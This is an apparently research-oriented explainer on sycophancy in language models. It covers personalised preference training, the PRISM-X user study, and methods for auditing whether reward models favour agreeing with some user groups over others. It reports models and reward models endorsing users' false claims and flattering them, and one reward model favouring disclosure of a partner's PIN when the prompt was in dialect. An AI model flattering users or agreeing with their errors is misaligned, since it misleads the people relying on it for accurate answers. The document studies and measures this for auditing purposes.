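To find a set of reward models, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues start with a random pool of candidates and put the raters' comparisons in random order. At each comparison, they discard the candidates that get it wrong, unless all the remaining ones do. The survivor joins a new pool, and they repeat the process with new orderings and small random changes to the candidates. When raters contradict each other, the earlier comparison takes priority, so different orderings favour different people's tastes. This could preserve a taste that few raters share,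 without anyone having to label the groups. However, the theory behind it assumes that raters never choose inconsistently, and real raters often do.

It's also possible to train a model directly on the spread of people's answers. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on opinion surveys, using the share of people who gave each answer as the target:

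$$-\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log Q(y \mid x)$$

Here $P$ is the share of people who gave answer $y$ to question $x$, and $Q$ is the model's probability of giving it. The average distance between the two distributions was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on new questions afterwards. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. One very small model is too little evidence to tell how common such side effects are, but a company that trains this way should retest for sycophancy afterwards.

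### How personalised DPO works

Unlike disagreement-aware training, personalised DPO requires knowing who the user is. It gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the system places before the prompt as if it were ten extra words. Training adjusts these numbers together with the chat model to better predict that user's choices. Each embedding is a weighted mix of components that all users share, so the system can learn about one person partly from people with similar tastes.

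The penalty for each comparison is

$$-\,\alpha\,\log\sigma(\Delta_u)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\log\sigma(\Delta_0)$$

where $\Delta_u$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one when the model receives user $u$'s embedding. $\Delta_0$ is the same difference with a generic embedding, which the system uses for people it has no ratings from. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between individual and shared tastes.

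If someone keeps choosing answers that agree with them, their embedding can record this preference, and the model can then agree with them more. The model can use the embedding instead of inferring their taste from their dialect or politics, and the embedding is probably the more reliable cue.

### What happened when real users returned

Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalised DPO on the people whose ratings had trained the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the PRISM ratings from 2023, then invited the participants back almost two years later. The 530 people who returned, from 52 countries, each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

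- the base model, which had Meta's standard training but no PRISM ratings
- a pooled model, trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings
- a personalised model, trained with personalised DPO
- a prompted model, which received a written description of the user but no further training

Participants had four conversations with each model: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing.

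| Model | How often people chose its opening answer | Rating compared with the base model (out of 100) | Hypothetical weekly price compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group's ratings, not from adapting to the individual. People rated the personalised model only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one, and the two did not differ significantly in how often people ranked them first after the full conversation. Personalisation did seem to do more than lengthen answers. When the researchers controlled for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more.

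The prompted model did poorly largely because its answers were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used fairly small open models and did not optimise the prompts, so commercial products that rely on written profiles probably do better.

GPT-5.4 scored the models' replies for sycophancy and three other traits on a ten-point scale. Taken together, the pooled and personalised models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy than the other two. With length and the other traits held constant, people rated models 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy. By this estimate, the increase in sycophancy accounts for about one point of the two trained models' roughly five-point advantage in ratings, and more specific answers account for about two. These are correlations, so the breakdown is rough.

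The result supports the idea that preference training makes models more sycophantic because people reward sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about personalisation, because the 0.50 figure combines the pooled and personalised models. The scoring also covered flattery and avoiding disagreement, not just endorsing false claims.

The main results average over participants, so they don't show whether the increase was larger for some users than for others. Researchers could test this by sending the personalised model the same false claims with different participants' embeddings. If the model agreed more when it received the embeddings of people who had favoured agreement in 2023, it would have learned who likes to be agreed with. Keeping the wording identical would avoid the main difficulty of testing the effects of dialect.

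### Personalisation without user profiles

A pooled model can also learn some individual tastes. Kirk and colleagues note that people with different preferences tend to ask about different things, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn which answers people usually prefer for each kind of question. This is more likely with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts. If they returned to the same subjects and wrote in the same style two years later, the pooled model may already have suited them fairly well. That could explain why individual embeddings added so little.

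This closely resembles the third link of the hypothesis about agreement gaps, in which a reward model learns to associate a cue in the prompt with a preference for agreement. If the explanation is right, a company can't guarantee equal treatment just by leaving out profiles and embeddings.

Differences between users may also grow during a conversation. In the human conversations, when a user became more sycophantic, for example by praising the model or agreeing with it without good reason, the model tended to be more sycophantic in its next reply. Users also tended to become more sycophantic after the model did. Both effects were small, but a slight initial difference between two users could still grow over many turns.

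The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, and the model became less sycophantic after the simulated user became more sycophantic. The simulated users ranked the four models in the right order overall, but when they held their own conversations, they identified the participant's favourite only 32% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time. Most published research on personalisation relies on simulated users. These results suggest such tests could miss an agreement gap between real people or misjudge its size.

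### The case for personalisation, and its cost

A model without personalisation gives everyone answers that suit the average rater, which can serve people with unusual needs or tastes badly. Many people also want personalisation. Among the returning participants, the share whose description of an ideal AI mentioned personalised guidance rose from 42% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of methods that learn from explicit choices, as personalised DPO does, at 74 on average, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

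But the ratings that teach a model someone's taste in answers can also teach it that the person dislikes correction. In the earlier example of shared mistakes, ordinary training on an evenly mixed pool produced 39% agreement with every user. Fully personalised training would produce 87% agreement with people who hold the mistaken belief and 16% with the rest. Since five in eight of group A's members hold the belief but only one in eight of group B's do, average agreement would be 61% for group A and 25% for group B. This 36-point gap would arise even though the company mixed its raters evenly and never told the model who belonged to which group.

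In this example, personalisation helps people who prefer correction, who get it 84% of the time instead of 61%, but it harms the people who most need correcting.

The argument that the model is only giving those people what they want is convincing for matters of taste, but much less so for facts. People who ask about antibiotics want to recover, and agreement doesn't help them do that, even if they enjoy reading it. People can reward answers in the moment that lack the accuracy they say they want, and a system that learns only from their choices will learn to give those answers.

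Giving a model a user's profile doesn't inevitably make it much more likely to agree inappropriately. In the profile experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the increase in inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The average increase fell from 7 points to about 4 when a long, unrelated conversation about science and coding came between the profile and the question. The researchers suggest that apps could summarise profiles differently, or leave them out when a question calls for factual correction.

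### What can vary between users

A sensible compromise is to personalise how a model corrects people, but not whether it does. One user might get two blunt sentences in Hindi and another a gentle explanation in English, but both would learn that antibiotics don't work on flu. This applies only when the same answer is correct for both users. Someone who has developed bacterial pneumonia after flu, for example, may well need antibiotics.

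*OP-Bench* (2026), a test for chatbots with memory, distinguishes three ways personalisation can go too far. A model may accept a false fact, confirm a memory it doesn't have, or always take the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. The first two are errors whoever the user is. Answers that depend on values can vary more between users, but a model can respect someone's faith and still tell them they treated their sister unfairly.

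Values are harder to separate from agreement than language or length are. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for an AI judge based on values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained Llama 3.2 3B with the judge's scores. Across 20 values, inappropriate agreement was on average 3 points higher when the instructions promoted the value than when they promoted its opposite, and 6 points higher for supportiveness. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a company that lets users choose a "supportive" assistant should state that support doesn't include endorsing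 mistakes.

The choice of training data could help a model adapt its style to each user without changing how readily it corrects them. A company could learn each user's tastes only from pairs of answers that reach the same verdict, since these can reveal a taste for short or gentle answers but not for agreement. It would then use a separate reward, which doesn't depend on the user, to train the model when to agree and when to correct. Agreeing answers are often warmer, though, so a learned taste for warmth could still favour them. The company would have to check whether the combined reward favours agreement more for some users than for others.

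## Auditing a reward model for unequal agreement

An auditor can test whether a reward model favours agreement more for some users than for others by having it score the same answers to the same claim while changing only who the user appears to be. This tests the third link of the hypothesis, that the reward model gives agreeing answers a larger bonus when a particular user cue is present. It also takes less work than testing a chat model, because a reward model gives a text practically the same score every time, so the auditor doesn't need repeated samples or a judge to classify the replies.

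### The matched-prompt audit

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose claims that are false for both groups of users. Keep those on which the reward model scores the correct answer higher when the user has stated no opinion.
2. Write the user's message once, then make two versions that differ only in the user cue.
3. Write several pairs of answers to each message. In each pair, one answer agrees with the claim and the other corrects it, in the same style and at the same length. Neither mentions the cue.
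4. Score every answer under both cues.
5. For each cue, subtract the mean reward of the correcting answers from the mean reward of the agreeing answers. The result is the reward tilt.
6. Subtract the tilt for cue B from the tilt for cue A.

In the flu example, cue A could be the Republican volunteer's profile and cue B the Democratic one. Suppose the mean rewards are as follows:

| | Agreeing answers | Correcting answers | Reward tilt |
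|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 4.1 | 3.9 | +0.2 |
| Cue B | 3.0 | 3.3 | −0.3 |

The tilt toward agreement, meaning the agreeing answer's score minus the correcting answer's, is 0.5 points larger with cue A. An auditor who compared only the agreeing answers would get a difference of 1.1, but the correcting answers also score 0.6 points higher with cue A. That 0.6 is a bonus for any answer to group A and has no effect on training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw scores for different prompts need not share a zero point, so the auditor must calculate the tilt within each prompt before comparing prompts.

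Some claims are false for one group and reasonable for the other, especially in medicine. Demir and colleagues faced this problem when they built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. An AI model following a written policy labelled 1,737 pairs as deserving the same answer and 379 as needing different ones, for instance because the trait changes a health risk. For the remaining 466, either approach was reasonable. An audit of agreement should use only claims that deserve the same answer for both groups.

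Matching the answers is difficult because reward models react to many features besides agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models and found that an older one rewarded wordiness, while several newer ones penalised it even in correct answers. When the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The scores also depended slightly on how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. Polite corrections are often long and hedged, so a careless auditor could mistake a penalty on hedging for a preference for agreement. The safest method is to have one writer produce both answers, changing as few words as possible between them.

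Using the same answers under both cues makes the difference between the tilts more reliable than either tilt alone. If the corrections are slightly too long, for example, the extra length shifts both tilts by the same amount, and this effect cancels out when one tilt is subtracted from the other, unless the reward model treats length differently for the two groups.

### Controls

Any description of a user might change the scores, as Harry and colleagues' experiment with psychological profiles suggested. The auditor should therefore include prompts with no cue and prompts with an irrelevant cue, such as volunteering for a chess club or a birdwatching group. If the tilts for chess players and birdwatchers also differ by 0.5, the difference between the party volunteers is weak evidence of political bias.

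True claims help to separate a taste for agreement from plain inaccuracy. Suppose the user correctly says that antibiotics don't work on flu, and the auditor scores answers that agree and answers that wrongly contradict them. If the tilt is again 0.5 higher for group A, the reward model favours agreeing with that group whether it is right or wrong. If the tilt is 0.5 lower for group A, the reward model is worse at telling true from false on that group's prompts. Most results will fall somewhere between these cases. If $D_{\text{false}}$ and $D_{\text{true}}$ are the differences in tilt on the two kinds of claim, a rough breakdown is

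$$\text{agreement part} = \frac{D_{\text{false}} + D_{\text{true}}}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy part} = \frac{D_{\text{false}} - D_{\text{true}}}{2}$$

This assumes that poor accuracy affects the reward model equally on true and false claims, which is more plausible if the auditor builds both kinds of claim from the same facts.

Each claim also needs several wordings. *SyPS* (2026) found that a chat model's sycophancy depends on social cues in the message, such as confidence, distress or a wish for validation, and that testing a single neutral wording may understate the risk. The auditor could write tentative, confident and worried versions of the flu message and combine each with both cues. A difference in tilt that appears in only one version could be an accident of phrasing.

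Finally, the confidence interval has to reflect the number of claims, not the number of scores. Sixty answers to the flu message help measure the tilt on flu, but not on vaccines or tax. A simple way to get the interval is to draw claims at random with replacement, keep every wording, cue and answer for each claim drawn, recalculate the difference, and repeat a few thousand times. If the difference in tilt varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.5 points requires about 32 claims, and the same chance of detecting 0.1 points requires about 780.

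### From tilts to predicted replies

If all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, training adds $\beta$ times the tilt to the log-odds of agreement, as in the earlier worked example. If the model initially agrees 30% of the time, the odds are 0.43 to 1. At $\beta = 2$, a tilt of +0.2 for group A multiplies these odds by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$, and a tilt of −0.3 for group B multiplies them by $e^{-0.6} \approx 0.55$. The trained model would agree with group A about 39% of the time and with group B about 19%. Auditors outside the company rarely know $\beta$, so they should report a range of possible gaps. With the same tilts, the gap would be 10 points at $\beta = 1$ and 37 points at $\beta = 4$.

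Real rewards vary within each class of answer, which can change the prediction a lot. If half the correcting answers score 1 point above their average and half score 1 point below, while the agreeing answers all score the same, the tilts don't change. But at $\beta = 2$ training favours the best corrections enough that agreement falls to 15% for group A and 6% for group B. If the corrections varied like this only under cue A, the gap would reverse, and the model would agree with group A 15% of the time and with group B 19%.

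An auditor with many answers per class can avoid the assumption by averaging $e^{\beta r}$ over each class, as Shapira and colleagues did for values of $\beta$ from 1 to 100. But when $\beta$ is high, one or two top-scoring answers determine the average, and a few dozen answers may not include the ones a chat model would eventually produce.

The effect of a tilt also depends on the training method. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only agreement affected the reward, this division would give a tilt of 0.02 the same effect on training as a tilt of 2. In practice, many other qualities affect the reward and keep the standard deviation up. For a model trained this way, an auditor should report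 each tilt as a fraction of the standard deviation of rewards among the chat model's own answers to that prompt.

Hand-written pairs isolate agreement, but a chat model may flatter each group in its own way, for example by appealing to personal freedom for one user and to fairness for another. An audit that uses identical answers for every group would miss this. After the matched test, the auditor should also sample the chat model's answers under each cue, sort them by whether they agree with the user, and recalculate the tilts.

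### The matching audit of the ratings

If the company kept the ratings and a code for each rater, an auditor can look for the same pattern in the data. For each comparison on a false claim, let $\Delta$ be 1 if only the first answer agrees with the user, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do. Let $R$ be 1 for raters from group A and 0 for raters from group B, and let $C$ be 1 for prompts with cue A and 0 for prompts with cue B. A logistic regression then models the probability $P$ that the rater picks the first answer:

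$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + \Delta\,(b_0 + b_1 R + b_2 C + b_3 RC) + \text{controls}$$

The constant $a$ captures a habit of picking whichever answer comes first, and the controls include differences in length, warmth and hedging. The rater's group and the user cue appear only together with $\Delta$, because they are the same for both answers and can't explain a choice between them on their own.

Three simple patterns show what the coefficients mean. The percentages are how often raters prefer agreement to correction.

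| | A's raters, cue A | A's raters, cue B | B's raters, cue A | B's raters, cue B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater groups differ in taste | 65% | 65% | 45% | 45% | $b_1 = 0.82$, $b_2 = b_3 = 0$ |
| All raters react to the cue | 65% | 45% | 65% | 45% | $b_2 = 0.82$, $b_1 = b_3 = 0$ |
| Raters favour their own group | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | $b_3 = 0.81$, $b_1 = b_2 = -0.41$ |

Mixing the raters evenly would remove a gap caused by different tastes, but not one caused by a shared reaction to the cue. In this example, raters' loyalty to their own group produces no gap if the pool is balanced or if each group judges only its own prompts. But if 80% of the raters belong to group A and all raters judge all prompts, they prefer agreement 58% of the time with cue A and 52% with cue B. From the same starting point, the model would then agree with group A 45% of the time and with group B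 33%.

The regression needs some raters from each group on each group's prompts, for the reasons Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave. If choices are independent and close to even, detecting a five-point difference in preference between the two cues takes about 3,100 mixed pairs. Detecting an interaction, where the cue's effect differs by five points between the two groups of raters, takes about 12,500. Choices by the same rater or about the same claim tend to resemble each other, so the auditor should cluster by both and expect to need more pairs.

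The closest published analysis is by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who graded the answers in three public datasets for agreeableness and the users' claims for validity. The two answers were equally agreeable in 40% of Anthropic's comparisons, 52% of Arena's and 70% of Community Alignment's, and these ties provide no evidence of how much a rater favors agreement. Excluding them leaves about 9,900 of Community Alignment's 32,891 comparisons, and only some of those concern false claims. The researchers split their results by the claim and by how open the user seemed to disagreement, but not by rater group or user cue. They therefore measured something close to $b_0$ but did not estimate the other three coefficients.

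### Published measurements of agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured reward tilt without varying who the user was. They used factual questions to which earlier researchers had added a user's mistaken opinion. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think so but aren't sure. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each prompt, a chat model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

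The tilt was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The three reward models had similar rates despite their different sizes. The models usually favoured correction but rewarded the mistake on a large minority of prompts, which an average over all prompts could easily have hidden. An audit of two groups should therefore report the share of claims with a positive tilt for each cue as well as the average.

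The researchers then checked whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different chat model write several answers to each, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As the number of answers per prompt grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. This is the best evidence that an auditor's tilt measurements are relevant to users, because the answers came from a model not used in the measurements. However, it confirms only the direction of the change, and the test selected among finished answers, which is simpler than training.

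The main weakness is that style may be confounded with agreement. A model told to support the user may also write more warmly and confidently, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the positive tilts could therefore reflect higher reward for encouraging prose rather than for agreement.

Fein and colleagues used newer reward models and shorter answers, which leave less room for style. They took multiple-choice questions that each reward model got right, added a suggestion from the user, and recorded how often the model gave its highest score to the suggested answer.

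| Reward model | Backs a wrong suggestion | Backs a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

The last two rows show why an audit should include true claims. AllenAI-Llama-8B and DeBERTa backed wrong suggestions about equally often. But when the user supported the right answer, AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never abandoned it, while DeBERTa did so 40% of the time, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly before. AllenAI-Llama-8B's errors look like sycophancy, but DeBERTa's are partly confusion, because a preference for agreement can't explain why it rejected right answers the user endorsed.

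Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting a single direction from the reward models' internal representations. This worked for length and hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones. Apparently these models don't represent sycophancy separately from useful signals.

### Published measurements of identity

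The audit by Demir and colleagues handles the user cue correctly by changing the prompt while keeping the answer fixed. They took the prompt pairs that deserved the same answer, had a chat model write 16 answers to each prompt, and kept only the answers with no racial or gendered words. A Skywork reward model then scored each answer under both versions of the prompt. The same answer scored higher under the white version in 69% of comparisons and under the male version in 74%, with an average advantage of about 0.24 points in both cases.

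If the reward model scores every answer higher under the white version of a prompt by the same amount, that advantage cancels in training. A smaller effect remains, which is a bonus for answers that suit the prompt they were written for. Answers written for the white version scored 0.33 points higher under the white version than under the Black one. Answers written for the Black version also scored higher under the white version, but by only 0.15 points. The bonus is half the difference between these figures, or about 0.09 points. For gender it was 0.15. The chat model's developers had first trained it on examples that mentioned no people, so its answers to the two versions were nearly alike, which left little difference for the reward model to score.

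When Demir and colleagues trained the chat model with GRPO against this reward model, its answers to the two versions of the prompt grew less alike, and the reward model came to give higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt. The trained model's yes-or-no decisions about people also differed more by race and gender than before training. These results support the idea that optimisation amplifies small differences in reward, but the differences were in the general content of the answers, which nobody classified by whether they agreed with the user.

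Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, reported much larger effects. They trained reward models on public data and then put a sentence such as "I am a woman." in front of an answer. Their main example used Reddit comments giving legal advice, with upvotes in place of raters' judgments. When two copies of a comment differed only in that sentence, the reward model preferred the copy with it 98.8% of the time. The model's accuracy on ordinary pairs was 79%. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse comment reduced this by 18 points, and adding "I am black." reduced it by 15.

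The sentence describes whoever is answering, not the user who asked. A Reddit commenter might mention being a woman before giving advice, and voters might trust her more for it. So the test shows that a reward model can be very sensitive to identity, but it doesn't measure an agreement gap. Researchers could look for one by moving the sentence into the user's message and checking whether it changes the reward model's choice between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them.

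The experiment suggests that reward models learn much of their reaction to identity from the ratings and the rated answers, as the hypothesis requires. Kumar and colleagues started from several language models with different preferences about race and gender, but after reward training on the same Reddit data, the models had similar preferences. On Anthropic's data, whose answers are machine-generated, the preference for identity statements reversed, and the reward models usually favoured answers without them.

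### Dialect and opinions

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) audited 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the US and Canada speak. They used software rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 comparisons from standard English into African American Language. Every reward model then matched the original choices less often, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one model switched from favouring a refusal to favouring an answer that gave a PIN.

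The translations are a weakness. One contains the word "uploat", which a reward model could reasonably mark down in any dialect. All 17 models preferred standard English on the translated answers, but the results were mixed on pairs written by people, with slightly more models favouring African American Language. Those pairs are also an imperfect test, because the texts were mostly tweets with no prompt.

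The mirroring test comes closer to measuring whether the user's identity affects the score. Mire and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, the reward models preferred the standard English answer, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. With a standard English prompt, they preferred it by 0.39 to 0.96. The preference was slightly weaker with the African American Language prompt in 13 of the 17 models, so the models seem to respond a little to the user's dialect and far more to the dialect of the answer.

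An audit of agreement could add false claims to these prompts and write every answer in standard English, so that only the user's dialect varied. The loss of accuracy makes the true-claim control essential, because a reward model that handles a dialect poorly may fail to favour corrections for its speakers, which would look like a bias towards agreeing with them.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models favour. Seven reward models scored every answer option in surveys of American opinion. Elle turned each set of scores into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely they matched overall depended mainly on the model, perhaps partly because a reward model whose scores differ little produces nearly even percentages, which are never very far from a survey's. But the ranking of groups by how well they matched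 was fairly consistent across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The groups that matched best included people from the American South and people with less formal education.

A reward model that always favours one side of a debate will match the opinions of the group that holds that view without agreeing more with its members, because it scores the answers identically whoever asks. Elle's last experiment is more relevant. It put a description of a person before each question, in three formats, and tested whether the scores moved towards the opinions of that person's group. They barely did, and most models matched the groups better without the description.

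This is modest evidence against the third link. If these reward models had learned that conservative users like conservative answers, mentioning the user's politics should have had more effect. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, the user described had not expressed a view, and the questions had no false answers to endorse.

| Audit | Where the identity cue appears | Compares agreeing and correcting answers? |
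|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Nowhere | Yes |
| Fein and colleagues | Nowhere | Yes |
| Demir and colleagues | In the user's prompt | No |
| Kumar and colleagues | In the answer | No |
| Mire and colleagues | In the prompt, the answer or both | No |
| Elle | In text before the question | No |

Shapira and colleagues come closest to the audit described here, because they measure reward tilt and link it to behaviour. Their work lacks a user cue, but Demir and colleagues show how to add one. Nobody appears to have published a study that combines the two, so there is no direct evidence on whether today's reward models score agreement higher for some users than for others. The experiment would take little compute. With 1,000 claims, 128 answers to each and two cues, an open reward model would have to score 256,000 short texts.

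### Working without the reward model

Companies rarely release the reward models behind their products. If a chat model's weights are public, along with those of the version before preference training, an auditor can recover the tilt from the two, using the same rearranged formula as DPO:

$$\beta \times \text{tilt} = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{agreeing}} \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \;-\; \operatorname*{average}_{\text{correcting}} \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

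In the worked case, training made agreeing answers to group A 1.30 times as likely and correcting answers 0.87 times as likely. The logarithm of 1.30/0.87 is 0.4, which is the tilt of 0.2 times $\beta = 2$. Mire and colleagues used these ratios to score the DPO models in their audit. The method also works for RLHF, but less exactly, because practical training only approximates the formula. Using answers of equal length is especially important here because the logarithms add up over every word.

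An auditor who has the ratings but not the reward model can train a new one on them, as Kumar and colleagues did. The copy won't match the company's model exactly, but their results suggest that it would respond similarly to identity even if it were trained from a different starting model. Using a public reward model trained on other data is much less informative. The five that Fein and colleagues tested favored wrong suggestions at rates from 24% to 63%, so one model's tilt doesn't reliably predict another's. When the rewards come from an AI judge and the auditor knows its instructions, the auditor can have the judge compare the matched pairs directly, in both orders, and use the log-odds that it picks the agreeing answer in place of the tilt.

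An auditor with access only to the finished chat model is limited to behavioural tests like those described earlier. Agreement rates of 39% and 19% differ by 1.0 in log-odds. This equals $\beta$ times the 0.5 difference in tilt only if the starting model treated both groups alike, which the auditor can't check without access to that model.

An auditor with a small budget can also use an earlier version of the model to choose which claims to test. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) used related models to look for the fifth of questions on which a user's opposing opinion most often changed the final model's answer. For Tülu 3 70B, 90% of the questions picked using the version from the preceding training stage were in that fifth, compared with 50% for a sibling model trained from the same base and 20% expected by chance. A difference between two groups of users has the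 most room to appear on these questions.

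## Finding the cause of a gap and reducing it

An agreement gap in a finished model could come from any stage of its training, or from the app around it. To find the cause, an investigator has to change one stage at a time and see whether the gap changes too.

| Possible cause | Observation that would separate it from the rater pool |
|---|---|
| Text the model first learned from | The base model already shows the gap |
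| Example answers | The gap appears after training on example answers, before any preference training |
| The reward model's own base model | The gap changes when the company retrains the reward model from a different base on the same ratings |
| The models that wrote the rated answers | The gap changes when other models write the answers |
| An AI judge or its written rules | The gap changes with the judge's instructions while the human ratings stay the same |
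| Memory or hidden instructions in the app | The gap disappears when the user cue reaches the model in the message itself, outside the app |

### Causes that come before the ratings

Training on ordinary text makes models tend to agree with people. In one test, Yang and colleagues gave models a short autobiography of the user, followed by an opinion question with two possible answers. A neutral model would side with the user half the time. The three base models, trained only to predict text, sided with the user 71–72% of the time. They may have learned that people who describe themselves a certain way usually appear in text alongside others who think like them. If that association is stronger for some groups than for others, a gap could exist before anyone rates an answer.

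The next possible source to check is the example answers used in training. Yang and colleagues estimate that the three model families saw between 7 and 43 times as many training examples at this stage as in preference training. They also identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. In every family, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers, and datasets built around invented personas tended to score high. Persona datasets are an obvious place to look for an agreement gap, because they pair descriptions of people with ways of answering them. But the high-scoring texts also contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone.

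Even a gap that appears at this stage could come from raters indirectly. Developers often have a stronger commercial model write the example answers, and that model has had preference training of its own. A small open model could therefore inherit a gap from another company's raters.

### What a reward model inherits

A reward model starts as a language model, so it has leanings before it is trained on any ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as the answer. The Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and the Llama-based ones to words about individual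 achievement and freedom. The word probabilities of the original language models differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both base models on the same data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. But models based on Qwen still differed from those based on the other two families after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's reward models still differed after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

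This seems to conflict with the result from Kumar and colleagues, described earlier, that reward models from different bases reacted similarly to identity statements. Both results could hold if the Reddit ratings contained a strong signal about those statements, while ordinary comparisons contain little information about whether love is better than freedom. If so, a reward model is most likely to keep an inherited leaning where the ratings rarely test it. Many datasets contain few mixed pairs from any particular group of users, so a base model's association between that group and agreement might well survive.

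To tell whether a gap comes from the ratings or the base model, a company could train four reward models, one for each combination of two base models and two sets of ratings. If the reward tilt varies mainly with the ratings, the raters or their assignment are probably responsible. If it varies mainly with the base model, better raters won't help much, and the company should change the base model or collect more mixed pairs.

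### AI judges and memory

An AI judge can teach a model to agree inappropriately even when no human rates its answers. In an experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the judge's instructions either promoted or discouraged values such as supportiveness. The resulting difference in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. This shows that training can gradually amplify a judge's leaning, but the experiment did not compare groups of users. A judge told to be "respectful of the user's background" might apply that rule more generously to some backgrounds than to others. The company can check for this by changing the judge's instructions and retraining, while keeping the human ratings the same.

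Memory is the easiest possible cause to test, because the company can turn it off. It has to turn off retrieved conversations as well as the written profile, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding a long personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points even without a profile, and even when the conversation belonged to someone else.

If the gap disappears when memory is off, the raters may still be responsible. Memory might only supply the fact that the user volunteers for a particular party, while the ratings trained the model to agree more with that party's volunteers. An investigator can check this by putting the same fact in the user's message and testing again through the API. If the gap returns, memory was only the source of that fact.

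### Comparing checkpoints

Developers usually save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. An investigator can give every checkpoint the same false claims with the same user cues and see when the gap appears. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) has a useful design for this, although it doesn't compare groups of users. It tests 13 checkpoints from five model families and asks each question 81 times in each format, once on its own and twice with each of 40 kinds of suggestion, one favouring the right answer and one favouring a wrong answer. Adding user cues would show at which stage a model begins to respond differently to the same suggestion depending on the user cue.

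The checkpoints have to come from immediately before and after preference training. In the opinion test that Yang and colleagues used, OLMo 3 sided with the user 79.6% of the time after training on example answers and 93.5% of the time in its final version. Preference training added only 2.2 points of that 13.9-point rise, and a later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers added the other 11.7. Someone who compared only the first and last of these checkpoints might wrongly blame the ratings for the whole rise.

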